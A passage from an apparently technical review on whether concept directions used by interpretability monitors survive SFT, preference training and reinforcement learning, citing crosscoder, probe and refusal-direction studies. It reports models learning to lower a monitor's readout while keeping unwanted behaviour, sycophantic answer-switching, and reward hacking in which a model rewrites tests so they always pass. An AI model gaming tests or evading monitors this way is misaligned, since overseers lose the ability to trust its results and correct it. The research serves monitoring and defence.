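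Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 snapshots of Pythia models, taken from the start of pretraining to step 143,000. Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. This is more stable than it sounds, because the snapshots are concentrated near the beginning. Many features first form around step 1,000, and 11 of the snapshots come from before then, so a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in only 66% of the snapshots.

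Most of the features' directions turned by almost 90° around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through pretraining. A developer who anchored a concept from the first step would have to hold it in place through this turn. Afterwards the directions rotated gradually, and the final ones still clearly resembled those just after the turn. However, the model was still training on the same broad mixture of text during this period, which is a much gentler test than SFT on a narrow mixture.

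Whether a feature persists may also depend on what kind of feature it is. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, low-level and uninterpretable features faded between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and strengthened.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of the features that a base model and its chat version share. It compares the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer, using a dictionary of 73,728 features. It counts a feature as shared if the lengths of its directions in the two versions are within 20% of each other, and as belonging to one version if its direction in the other is less than about a fifth as long.

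They trained two kinds of crosscoder. The older kind penalises the length of every direction (an L1 penalty), which can shrink a weak but real direction to zero. The newer kind, BatchTopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the most active features in each batch.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 53,569 (73%) | 62,373 (85%) |
| Only in the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
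| Only in the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features with a cosine above 0.9 | 90% | 61% |

Minder and colleagues checked the supposedly chat-only features by measuring how well each explained the base model's activations. By this test, 67% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were also in the base model, compared with one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134. Chat training therefore seems to have created or removed very few features at this layer. Training a chat version of Gemma further on medical text produced no new features by the same BatchTopK count.

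The last row of the table matters more for a fixed monitor. A cosine of 0.9 means a direction has turned 26°, so suppressing the old direction would leave 44% of the distance between the averages. The BatchTopK crosscoder found that 39% of the shared features had turned at least that far, while the L1 crosscoder found only 10% for the same two models, so the share depends heavily on which crosscoder is used. Neither figure comes with a noise floor. Google's chat version had also gone through preference training, so SFT may not have caused all the turning.

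An average over tens of thousands of features is also a poor guide to the few that a developer wants to monitor. Several of the 134 chat-only features concerned refusal, including one that responded to requests for harmful instructions and one that responded to stereotypes. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether such features were new or were old ones that had begun to respond to different inputs. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which a base-only and a chat-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. A direction can therefore stay nearly the same through chat training while its meaning changes, and a monitor that reads it would then flag something other than the intended concept.

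Some individual features remain useful after fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a feature in a base Gemma model that signalled incorrect code, then tested the same feature in the instruction-tuned version. Its F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, fell about 6%, from 0.821 to 0.772. Steering with another feature corrected 4.04% of wrong programs in the base model and 2.93% in the tuned one, a drop of more than a quarter from an already low rate.

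### Suppressed features and rewritten ones

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning keeps the earlier features and changes how the model uses them, or replaces them. On the first view, SFT adds a thin wrapper around what the model already knows. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as the dominant view and gives reasons for it, including that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant, and that SFT mostly changes output words that carry style rather than content.

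The small number of new features in Gemma fits this view. Minder and colleagues took the roughly 2% of the dictionary's features that were most specific to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This closed half of the gap between predictions made from the base activations and the chat model's own predictions for the first few words of an answer. The crosscoder explained longer answers less well, and its reconstruction errors still contained much of the difference between the models.

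Part of the evidence that fine-tuning rewrites concepts comes from changes within individual layers. Chopra compared raw activations with sparse-autoencoder features on four tasks, including maths and resistance to jailbreaks. The cosine similarity between representations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.960 for the activations but fell as low as 0.557 for the features. Deeper layers changed more, so counts from a middle layer, such as those for Gemma, may overstate how much survives near the output.

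Neither of Chopra's figures directly measures a concept direction. The raw cosine measures a whole layer, so it can miss a change in one concept. The feature cosine can overstate a change, because an autoencoder trained on the original model switches features on and off at thresholds, and a small shift in the activations can produce a very different list of active features.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, also describe SFT as replacing features. They trained two Qwen models on maths by SFT and, separately, by reinforcement learning. Under both methods, the trained model shared most features with the base model, but SFT produced many more features found in only one of the two than reinforcement learning did. Many of the features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and lasted through the rest of training. SFT also damaged other abilities,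 and one model's score on commonsense questions fell from 77.6 to 30.1.

However, their crosscoders use the same kind of length penalty that produced mostly false chat-only features in Gemma, so the results may overstate how many features SFT replaced. The comparison over time may also be unreliable because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note elsewhere in the paper that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable.

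The two views may describe different stages of the same process. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Saxe and Sclocchi (2026) pretrained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact. Over much longer training, slow parameter drift erased the representations too. The models stopped using a rule sooner when the hidden variable behind it correlated more strongly with the visible tokens.

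On this account, a short SFT run would mostly suppress what the model had learned, and a long one would eventually rewrite it. The growing distance in Elcock and colleagues' models is consistent with such a slow change. But the robot policy's semantic structure dropped sharply at the beginning, so the order is not the same in every model. The timescales found with an artificial grammar may also not carry over to a language model's concepts, because the grammar's rules are cleanly separated.

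A feature can survive SFT but change direction, as many of Gemma's shared features did. The debate over suppression and erasure leaves out this common case, which matters to a developer who relies on a location because the feature is no longer where they expect it. If SFT only suppresses a hazardous concept, the monitor may keep working while the model stops producing the hazardous answers. The model would still have the knowledge, and further fine-tuning might bring the answers back.

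All of this evidence concerns emergent directions and features. A placed direction would at least be easier to track through SFT, because the developer knows where it started and can run the same tests at each checkpoint.

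## What preference training and reinforcement learning do to concept directions

Preference training and reinforcement learning commonly limit how far a model's outputs can move from those of a frozen reference copy. This limit may slow the movement of a concept's direction, but it cannot by itself keep it in place.

### What the objectives limit

In RLHF, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

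average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's own answer to the prompt x, R(x, y) is the reward for that answer, π_θ(y|x) is the answer's probability under the model, and π_ref is the reference copy. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective for RLVR, with β = 0 for recipes that drop the penalty.

When β is above 0, the best possible answer probabilities are

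π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes them add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a right and a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best probability for the right answer is 0.73, and with β = 0.5 it is 0.88. The formula determines only the probabilities of answers, so any two sets of parameters that produce these probabilities are equally good.

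DPO pursues the same goal with stored pairs of answers. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π_θ(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π_θ(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. Nothing enters this loss except four probabilities.

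These objectives can let a concept's direction move as long as the outputs stay the same. The quarter turn of the two-layer "sea" and "weather" network moved "sea" off the monitored axis, yet a KL penalty on the outputs would have been exactly zero. The penalty also covers only the prompts used in training, so a reinforcement learning run on maths problems never compares the two models' answers to harmful requests. The penalty can still indirectly help keep internal representations stable, as it partly did when Elcock and colleagues added it to SFT.

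None of these objectives refers to a probe or a direction, so any movement of a concept direction is a side effect. When training penalises a fixed readout, however, the model can learn to lower the readout's score while keeping the unwanted behaviour, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports.

### Toxic neurons that stayed but stopped firing

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early study of DPO, examines GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons in each. It describes each neuron by two vectors. The key k determines what the neuron responds to, and the value v determines what it adds to the residual stream. For an activation h, the neuron adds f(h · k) v, where f is close to zero for negative numbers and rises for positive ones.

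To find neurons that promote toxic language, the researchers trained a probe on about half a million online comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's last layer lowered the toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.305, as scored by an automated tool.

Lee and colleagues then built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and trained the model with DPO until it stopped improving, after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. All of them, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their versions before DPO.

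The difference was in the activations that reached those neurons. Small changes in many earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations away from the toxic keys. Suppose a neuron's key is the sea direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8). The average activation for sea text, (4, 1, 5), scores 6.4, so the neuron fires strongly. If earlier layers subtract (3.6, 0, 4.8) from that activation, the score falls to 0.4 and the neuron adds very little, although its key and value haven't changed.

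As a check, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. This turns a weak match into a strong one (0.4 becomes 4 in the example). Toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

This result is fairly encouraging for concepts routed into chosen neurons. DPO reduced the behaviour without moving the underlying ability out of the neurons that held it, so deleting those neurons afterwards should still remove much of the ability, though Lee and colleagues did not test this. A monitor with a fixed cut-off is at greater risk, because an offset shared by all text would lower every score even if the concept direction stayed the same.

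Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL term in RLHF-style losses is why the changes were so small and widely spread. They did not test this by varying β, and their data may have mattered as much. The preferred answers were GPT-2's own most likely continuations, which gave the model little new to learn. DPO on answers from people or a stronger model could change the weights more.

### Truthfulness and refusal in finished models

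How well a direction survives all later training seems to depend on the concept. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with models trained from them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained models were Meta's finished Instruct model and a Tulu 3 model that had gone through SFT only.

They computed a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and used the base model's direction as a frozen probe on the other models. On six sets of statements, the frozen probe's accuracy on the Instruct model was within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a probe fitted to that model, and it was higher on three. The base direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as that model's own direction did. This is good evidence that the old location still works for monitoring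 and steering. The direction may still have rotated moderately, since Tsatsos's frozen probes also kept working after rotations of 17° to 35°.

For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction for harmful versus harmless requests had a very low cosine similarity with the directions in both trained models. The table shows what happened when Du and colleagues removed or added each direction in the Instruct model. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

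| Direction used in the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

A developer who relied on the base model's refusal direction would have had almost no control over the finished model. The gap between the first two directions reflects different data and different SFT as well as preference training, because Meta trained its Instruct model from the same base as the Tulu model, not from the Tulu model itself.

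The low cosine may overstate how far a single concept's direction turned. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may have reflected the subject of a request more than a tendency to refuse. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction. If those choices differed between models, part of the low cosine comes from comparing directions at different layers or positions. The base direction did work in one case, making the Tulu SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests when added to it.

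Still, the contrast between the two concepts is plausible, because chat training deliberately teaches a model when to refuse, whereas the base model could already judge simple statements.

The same study looked at where models store facts. For each layer and token position, Du and colleagues replaced the activation from a false statement with the one from a matching true statement and measured how much the answer shifted towards "true". The maps of these shifts for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. The correlation is high partly because the method sets the lower half of the scores to zero, and individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

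In a further test, activations moved from the base model to the trained model almost always worked, but those moved the other way often failed. So the later layers of the trained model could still use the old code, but the model had also developed a new one. If this happened to a placed concept, a monitor at the old location could keep working even though suppressing the concept there didn't affect the new code.

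### One mechanism from SFT to reinforcement learning

Comparing base and finished models can't show which training stage caused a change. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one mechanism through the stages of two open training sequences, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. They studied a form of sycophancy in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the prompt contains a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B.

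In three chat models, eight attention heads accounted for most of the switching. Resetting these heads to the outputs they produce without the cue returned 69% to 92% of the switched answers to the correct option. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The heads involved were largely the same for four kinds of cue.

The heads seem to form in pretraining. Most base models also switched answers when they received the questions as plain text. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a trained model hardly changed how often the trained model switched. After training on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, the Llama 3.1 base model followed cues in chat format at least as often as the full Tulu SFT model.

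Adding a single direction had a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations at one layer from the SFT model's and added the average difference to the base model. On 120 test items, the base model then chose the cued wrong option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model and at most 18% for the base model with a random direction added. The shifted model also answered far fewer uncued questions correctly, so the direction probably changed more than this behavior.

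Cues gained influence in 12 of 13 tests between the DPO checkpoint and the final reinforcement learning checkpoint, but the gain was modest. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, the effect of the standard cues on the probability of the wrong option grew by about 5 percentage points. Meta's Instruct model, which has the same base, was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than Tulu's final model, so the choice of training recipe mattered more than the reinforcement learning stage.

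Gupta and colleagues tried to locate the change by running the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Their first control in the Tulu model failed because swapping random sets of layers moved it just as far when those sets included the layer of one important head. Later controls that avoided the relevant layers moved it less than 30% of the way. The change seems to involve the attention patterns of the middle layers, but its effect can also pass through other parts of the mechanism.

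In this study of heads and attention, the mechanism stayed where it was while its effect on the answers grew, a change that a test of location would miss. The study did not examine concept directions, but it suggests that if Fraser anchors sycophancy as planned, a given score could lead to more wrong answers after reinforcement learning than before, even if the anchor stays exactly in place. A developer would therefore have to check the cut-off against the model's behaviour.

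### Two measurements after reinforcement learning

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how far reinforcement learning turns concept directions. Both include models trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the group:

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

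If one of four answers is right, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 become scores of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive scores more probable and the others less probable.

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school maths problems. The concept was the distinction between 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. The cosine between the two models' directions for this concept averaged 0.453 but varied widely by layer. The direction hardly turned in the early layers. Around layer 15 of 28, the cosine fell to 0.17, a turn of 80°, before partly recovering.

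Tang and colleagues trained their own models. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the classic RLHF algorithm) with LoRA to improve a Qwen2-VL model's answers to questions about images, and GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school maths problems.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GRPO, length unknown | PPO with LoRA, 200 steps | GRPO, 750 steps |
| Concepts | Reasoning versus factual recall | Things shown in images | 18 concepts from maths problems, such as "minute" |
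| Direction | Difference between two group averages | Average of examples with the concept | Average of examples with the concept |
| Cosine with the old direction | 0.453 on average | 0.967 to 0.982 in the last layer measured | Above 0.99999 on average |
| Turn | 63° | 11° to 15° | About 0.2° |

Part of the gap comes from the two definitions of a direction. A capsule's axis is an average that includes what its examples share with other inputs. Suppose this shared part has length 20 and the concept adds a part of length 2 at right angles to it. If the concept's part turns by 63°, the axis turns by only 6°. The concept directions in Qwen2-VL could therefore have turned a lot even though the capsule axes turned only slightly.

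The same argument can't easily explain the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With those proportions, a 0.2° turn in the average allows a turn of only about 2° in the concept's part. For a 63° turn in the concept's part to turn the average by only 0.2°, the shared part would have to be about 280 times as long as the concept's.

The comparison is fairer when the measures from both papers include the shared part. Nabi also measured the drift of individual activations, which averaged 0.24 across the layers and reached 0.51 in the last layer. On the same scale, the averages that Tang and colleagues tracked drifted by about 0.03 at most after PPO and by less than 0.00001 after GRPO. Averaging over examples can cancel some movement, but hardly enough to explain this gap, so the two versions of Qwen3-0.6B do differ far more than the other pairs.

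Sampling noise may have lowered Nabi's cosines, but the paper gives no noise floor against which to judge this. The floor can be low even when a concept is perfectly decodable. If the two groups were 6 spreads apart, a probe would sort them almost perfectly, yet Varshney's formula gives a floor of only 0.64 for 200 examples per group and 1,024 coordinates. The real floor is probably higher, because both models received the same prompts. Noise in the concept direction also can't explain the drift of individual activations, because measuring that drift doesn't require estimating a direction.

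The two results may differ because of token position. Nabi took activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and reinforcement learning mainly changes how the model answers. Tang and colleagues followed words like "minute" wherever they occurred in a problem. The subject of the training explains little of the difference, because both GRPO runs used problems from the same maths dataset and both sets of concepts drew on it.

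The amount of training is a more plausible explanation. The GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B raised accuracy on new problems only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so the model's behaviour had barely changed either. In the PPO run, the directions in the last layer were still turning when training stopped. The length and learning rate of the run Nabi examined are unknown.

Nabi describes that checkpoint as the result of applying GRPO to the base model, but did not train it, and its history may also be more complicated. Alibaba released Qwen3-0.6B as both a pretrained model and a chat model. If the checkpoint's developer started from a different version than the one in the comparison, or first used SFT to teach the model a reasoning format, some of the turning was not caused by reinforcement learning.

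The amount of training and the checkpoint's history are therefore the most likely explanations for the gap, and the 63° figure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. Calculating the difference between group averages at each checkpoint of the other two runs would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of measure.

Nabi's result also doesn't show whether a monitor fitted before training would have failed, because the perfect score after training came from a refitted probe. If the groups' averages were 20 standard deviations apart and the examples scattered equally in every direction, the averages would still be 3.5 standard deviations apart along the old direction after an 80° turn, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. But suppressing the old direction would remove less than 2% of the distance between the averages.

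In the GRPO run, Tang and colleagues found changes in only a few concepts. In the last layer they measured, the spread of the examples of "minute" fell from 0.711 to 0.594, though a single extreme example can change this measure.

### Training on the model's own answers

The comparisons by Elcock and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than SFT does. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced.

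Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.01. If the SFT data contain that token, the gradient for its logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability) has size 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the token only about once in a hundred tries, so if this token alone earns a reward of 1, the average gradient is 0.01 × 0.99, about a hundred times smaller. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which reduces the difference to roughly tenfold. SFT can therefore move a model quickly towards answers it would almost never give, while reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives.

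Ordinary DPO does not have this property, because it trains on stored answers. The DPO experiment on toxicity was a partial exception, since GPT-2 itself generated the preferred continuations.

Zhu and colleagues examined the weights of public models to see which ones training had changed. Between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights were exactly the same after SFT, compared with 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. These models differ in data, learning rate and length of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy answers.

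Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a smaller change to a weight of 1 may be lost when the model is saved. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change. They conclude that reinforcement learning updates these weights, but by amounts too small to show up in bfloat16.

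They propose that the changes stay small because each on-policy step alters the output probabilities only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty. They also propose that the structure of the pretrained model directs these steps away from the principal directions of its weight matrices, the directions the matrices amplify most. In their measurements, reinforcement learning rotated these directions less than SFT did.

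Even with a limit on each step, small turns in the same direction would add up over a long run, and one of the models in the analysis had gone through more than 3,000 steps. The principal directions of a weight matrix are also different from concept directions. A concept that rarely appears in the training text, such as a hazardous field of biology, might depend mainly on directions that the matrices amplify only a little. If reinforcement learning concentrates its changes in those directions, the concept could move even while the principal directions stay still.

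The size of the weight update also varies widely between models. Gupta and colleagues found no change in susceptibility to cues after reinforcement learning in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, but its weights had changed only 1/45 as much as those of the 8-billion-parameter version.

The location of the changes is more predictable. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, depending on the type of weight, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs, so it depends on those coordinates as well as on what the model computes. A developer could use this by running a short trial of reinforcement learning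 on a copy of the model and checking whether the weights that change are ones that write to the anchor.

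## Keeping a concept in place or following it

A developer who relies on knowing a concept's location can try to hold it there during later training, or let it move and find its new location afterwards. The simplest way to hold an anchored concept would be to keep the anchor loss on, but no published experiment appears to have tried this on a language model. Researchers have tested most other remedies only on directions that emerged in training without being placed. The exceptions are a loss term that Javadi and colleagues used to keep the units of an image classifier stable, and a form of gradient routing that places an unwanted behaviour at a chosen location during reinforcement learning.

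### Constraining the weights

Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into pairs of directions. For each pair, the matrix turns an input direction into an output direction and multiplies its length by a number, the singular value. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty to SFT that discourages changes among the strongest pairs:

penalty = λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

W₀ is the original matrix and W is the current one. The columns of V and U are the input and output directions with the k largest singular values. The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries.

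Suppose W₀ is (3, 0; 0, 1) and k is 1. The penalty then covers only the top-left entry. If training changes the matrix to (3.2, 0; 0, 1.5), the penalty is 0.04λ. This comes entirely from the change of 0.2, and the larger change in the weaker direction adds nothing. Despite its name, the method doesn't prevent every rotation. If the matrix becomes (3, 0; 1, 1), the penalty is zero although the strongest output direction has turned by about 20°. The experiments protected 768 directions per matrix, so the penalty covers turns among those directions, but they can still turn towards unprotected ones.

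The test used three Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and about 25,000 maths examples. Compared with ordinary SFT, the penalty reduced the rotation of the strongest output directions in most layers and generally kept the average activation for each set of test prompts closer to its original position. This is encouraging for a fixed monitor, but the experiment did not measure any concept direction, and a concept's direction can rotate even if the average activation stays the same.

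The number of protected directions determines the cost. These are average scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Directions protected in each matrix | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 256 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 2,048 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| All 3,584 | 37.1 | 55.2 |

Protecting everything preserved the old abilities almost perfectly but halved the small gain in maths. In the Llama model, which had more room to improve, it cut the gain from 8.1 points to 0.6. With 768 directions, training took 6% more GPU-hours and about 63% more peak memory than ordinary SFT.

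After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model with protected SFT still scored higher than the one with ordinary SFT, at 45.6 against 43.2 on maths and 56.3 against 55.2 on other subjects. But the drift measurements cover only SFT, and the penalty does not protect the weak directions that a rare concept might depend on.

### Constraining the concepts themselves

A more direct approach penalises changes in a concept's score. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on logic problems mixed with general conversation, and recomputed the refusal direction during training. The direction drifted in all three models throughout the ten passes over the data. It moved fastest in the first pass, and the drift was strong in the layers near the output.

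Their method, ProCon, computes the refusal direction r once, before fine-tuning. For each token of each training answer, it then compares the activation's score along r with the score in the original model:

total loss = SFT loss + α × Σ |r · h_new − r · h_old|

The sum runs over all layers and answer tokens. In the sea example, a text whose score fell from 6.4 to 4.6 would add 1.8 to the sum. Movement at right angles to r adds nothing. ProCon therefore keeps the score a monitor uses stable, but a second copy of the concept could still form outside the old direction, and suppressing that direction would not affect the copy.

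With α at 0.1 or 0.2, ProCon reduced both the drift and the number of unsafe answers without hurting performance on the new task. With α at 1 or 2, the model became even safer but learned less. The drift was fastest at the beginning, so Du, Fan and colleagues then tried a strong penalty in the early steps only, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, and added about 1,000 safety examples. They report that this version balanced safety and performance better and helped to stabilise the direction.

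ProCon needs labelled harmful and harmless requests to find r, but its penalty needs no labels because it applies to every training example. Nobody appears to have tried the penalty with an anchored concept. In that case r would be the anchor, so a developer could apply the penalty even if the labels used to place the concept were no longer available.

Holding one direction in place may not be enough for a concept that occupies several. *RefusalGuard* (2026) builds on evidence that refusal depends on a "concept cone", a family of directions that can each affect it, and stabilises the components involved in refusal during fine-tuning. It reports substantially safer models with competitive performance on the new tasks. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related output tokens close to that of a reference model. This protects the model's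 behaviour but, like the KL penalty in Elcock and colleagues' SFT runs, could keep the concept in place only indirectly.

Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, hold many emergent features at once while training LoRA and similar add-ons. They use a frozen sparse autoencoder to choose two separate sets of features. The task set contains the features with the largest estimated effect on the new task's loss. The retention set contains the most active of the remaining features. They add two terms to the loss:

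λ₁ ‖(I − UUᵀ)ΔW‖² + λ₂ × average of ‖f(h_new) − f(h_old)‖²

ΔW is the change in the weights, and the columns of U span the directions of the task features. The λ₁ term penalises any part of ΔW that writes outside those directions. The λ₂ term, which the paper calls an anchor, penalises changes in f, the scores of the retained features. Unlike Fraser and Wielopolski's anchor term, it keeps existing features at their old values.

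Confining the weights isn't enough to protect the retained features, because feature directions overlap. Suppose the task direction is (1, 0) and a retained feature's score is measured along (0.6, 0.8). An update that shifts an activation by 2 along the task direction incurs no penalty under the λ₁ term, but it changes the retained score by 1.2.

The table gives results for an image model that learned to tell types of aircraft apart. Retained accuracy is its score on a separate set of everyday images, which was 78.2% before fine-tuning.

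| Added to LoRA | Aircraft accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3 | 53.1 |
| λ₁ term only | 59.8 | 66.3 |
| λ₂ term only, 128 most active features | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Both, 128 most active features | 60.1 | 72.0 |
| Both, 128 random features | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| Both, all features outside the task set | 60.0 | 66.4 |

Holding every feature outside the task set preserved less than holding 128 well-chosen ones, possibly because a penalty spread over thousands of features puts little weight on those that matter most. In a separate experiment, Kowsar and colleagues held every feature, including those in the task set, which hurt accuracy on the new task. This would be expected if the model has to change some of those features to learn the task.

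The method also worked in a language model, though less completely. Ordinary LoRA training on instructions reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on trivia questions from 61.5 to 27.6, while training with the two terms reduced it only to 43.5. The selective version also made the image model less accurate on a new task, recognising house numbers, where it scored 85.8% with the extra terms and 89.4% without.

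These results are promising for a developer with only a few concepts to monitor. The scores f come from fixed directions, so keeping them steady amounts to keeping a set of frozen probes accurate on the training data. In a causal test, setting the retained features to zero lowered retained accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while zeroing an equal number of random active features barely lowered it. For a placed concept, the developer could use its anchor in place of a feature's direction and would not need a sparse autoencoder.

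### Freezing layers

The activations at layer 10 depend only on the input and on the parameters up to that layer. If a developer freezes all of those parameters, the representation of a concept at layer 10 can't change direction, weaken or move elsewhere within the frozen layers. Freezing is the only remedy here that guarantees the concept stays in place, but it can prevent the model from learning. The later layers could still stop using the concept, as the head could in Kumar and colleagues' linear network.

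Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They gave each layer a new MLP for one subject, such as maths, alongside a frozen copy of the original MLP. Both MLPs used the same attention, embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and output matrix. Earlier work on pretraining had frozen all these shared parts and trained only the new MLPs, so they tested whether this would also work in later training.

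When the shared parts were frozen during reinforcement learning on maths, the reward stayed flat, even though the new MLPs could still change. With the shared parts unfrozen, reinforcement learning raised the maths score from 41.9 to 55.8. Freezing also limited SFT on tool use, which introduced new tokens for calling functions. With the embeddings and output matrix frozen, the model scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 it got without any training on tools. Unfreezing them raised the score to 46.4.

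Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly updates knowledge, which the MLPs can hold, while later training also has to change attention patterns. If so, reinforcement learning has to change the parts of a transformer that a developer would most like to freeze to keep a concept at a fixed address in the residual stream. They also train each subject separately and then average the shared parts across all the subjects' models, which could move a concept again.

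Freezing fewer parameters has not been a reliable alternative. Du, Fan and colleagues report that freezing a sparse set of safety-related weights did not stop fine-tuning from making models less safe, and that freezing whole layers that seemed important for safety worked poorly under realistic conditions.

### Placing a behaviour during reinforcement learning

A developer can also avoid most of the problem by placing the concept late, so that little or no training follows. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Reward hacking suits late placement because it becomes common during reinforcement learning.

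The GRAFT method freezes the existing model and adds two small sets of neurons to every MLP, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Both are active while the model produces answers. A monitor flags answers that contain a hack it can recognise. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with their gradient doubled, and all other answers update both adapters. In a separate coding environment where hacks are impossible, the model runs with only the retain adapter, which learns to work without the forget adapter. When training ends, the developers delete the forget adapter.

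The main test used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a number puzzle. The model had to return a function containing its solution and another function that tested it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor detected tests that always passed but missed other tricks, such as removing the rule that each number may be used only once. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts.

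With GRAFT, the complete model used always-passing tests on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero. When Ward and colleagues trained the same two adapters without routing and then deleted one, the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts, so adding and deleting neurons alone doesn't explain the result. After the deletion, the GRAFT model also kept much of what it had learned. In a version where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

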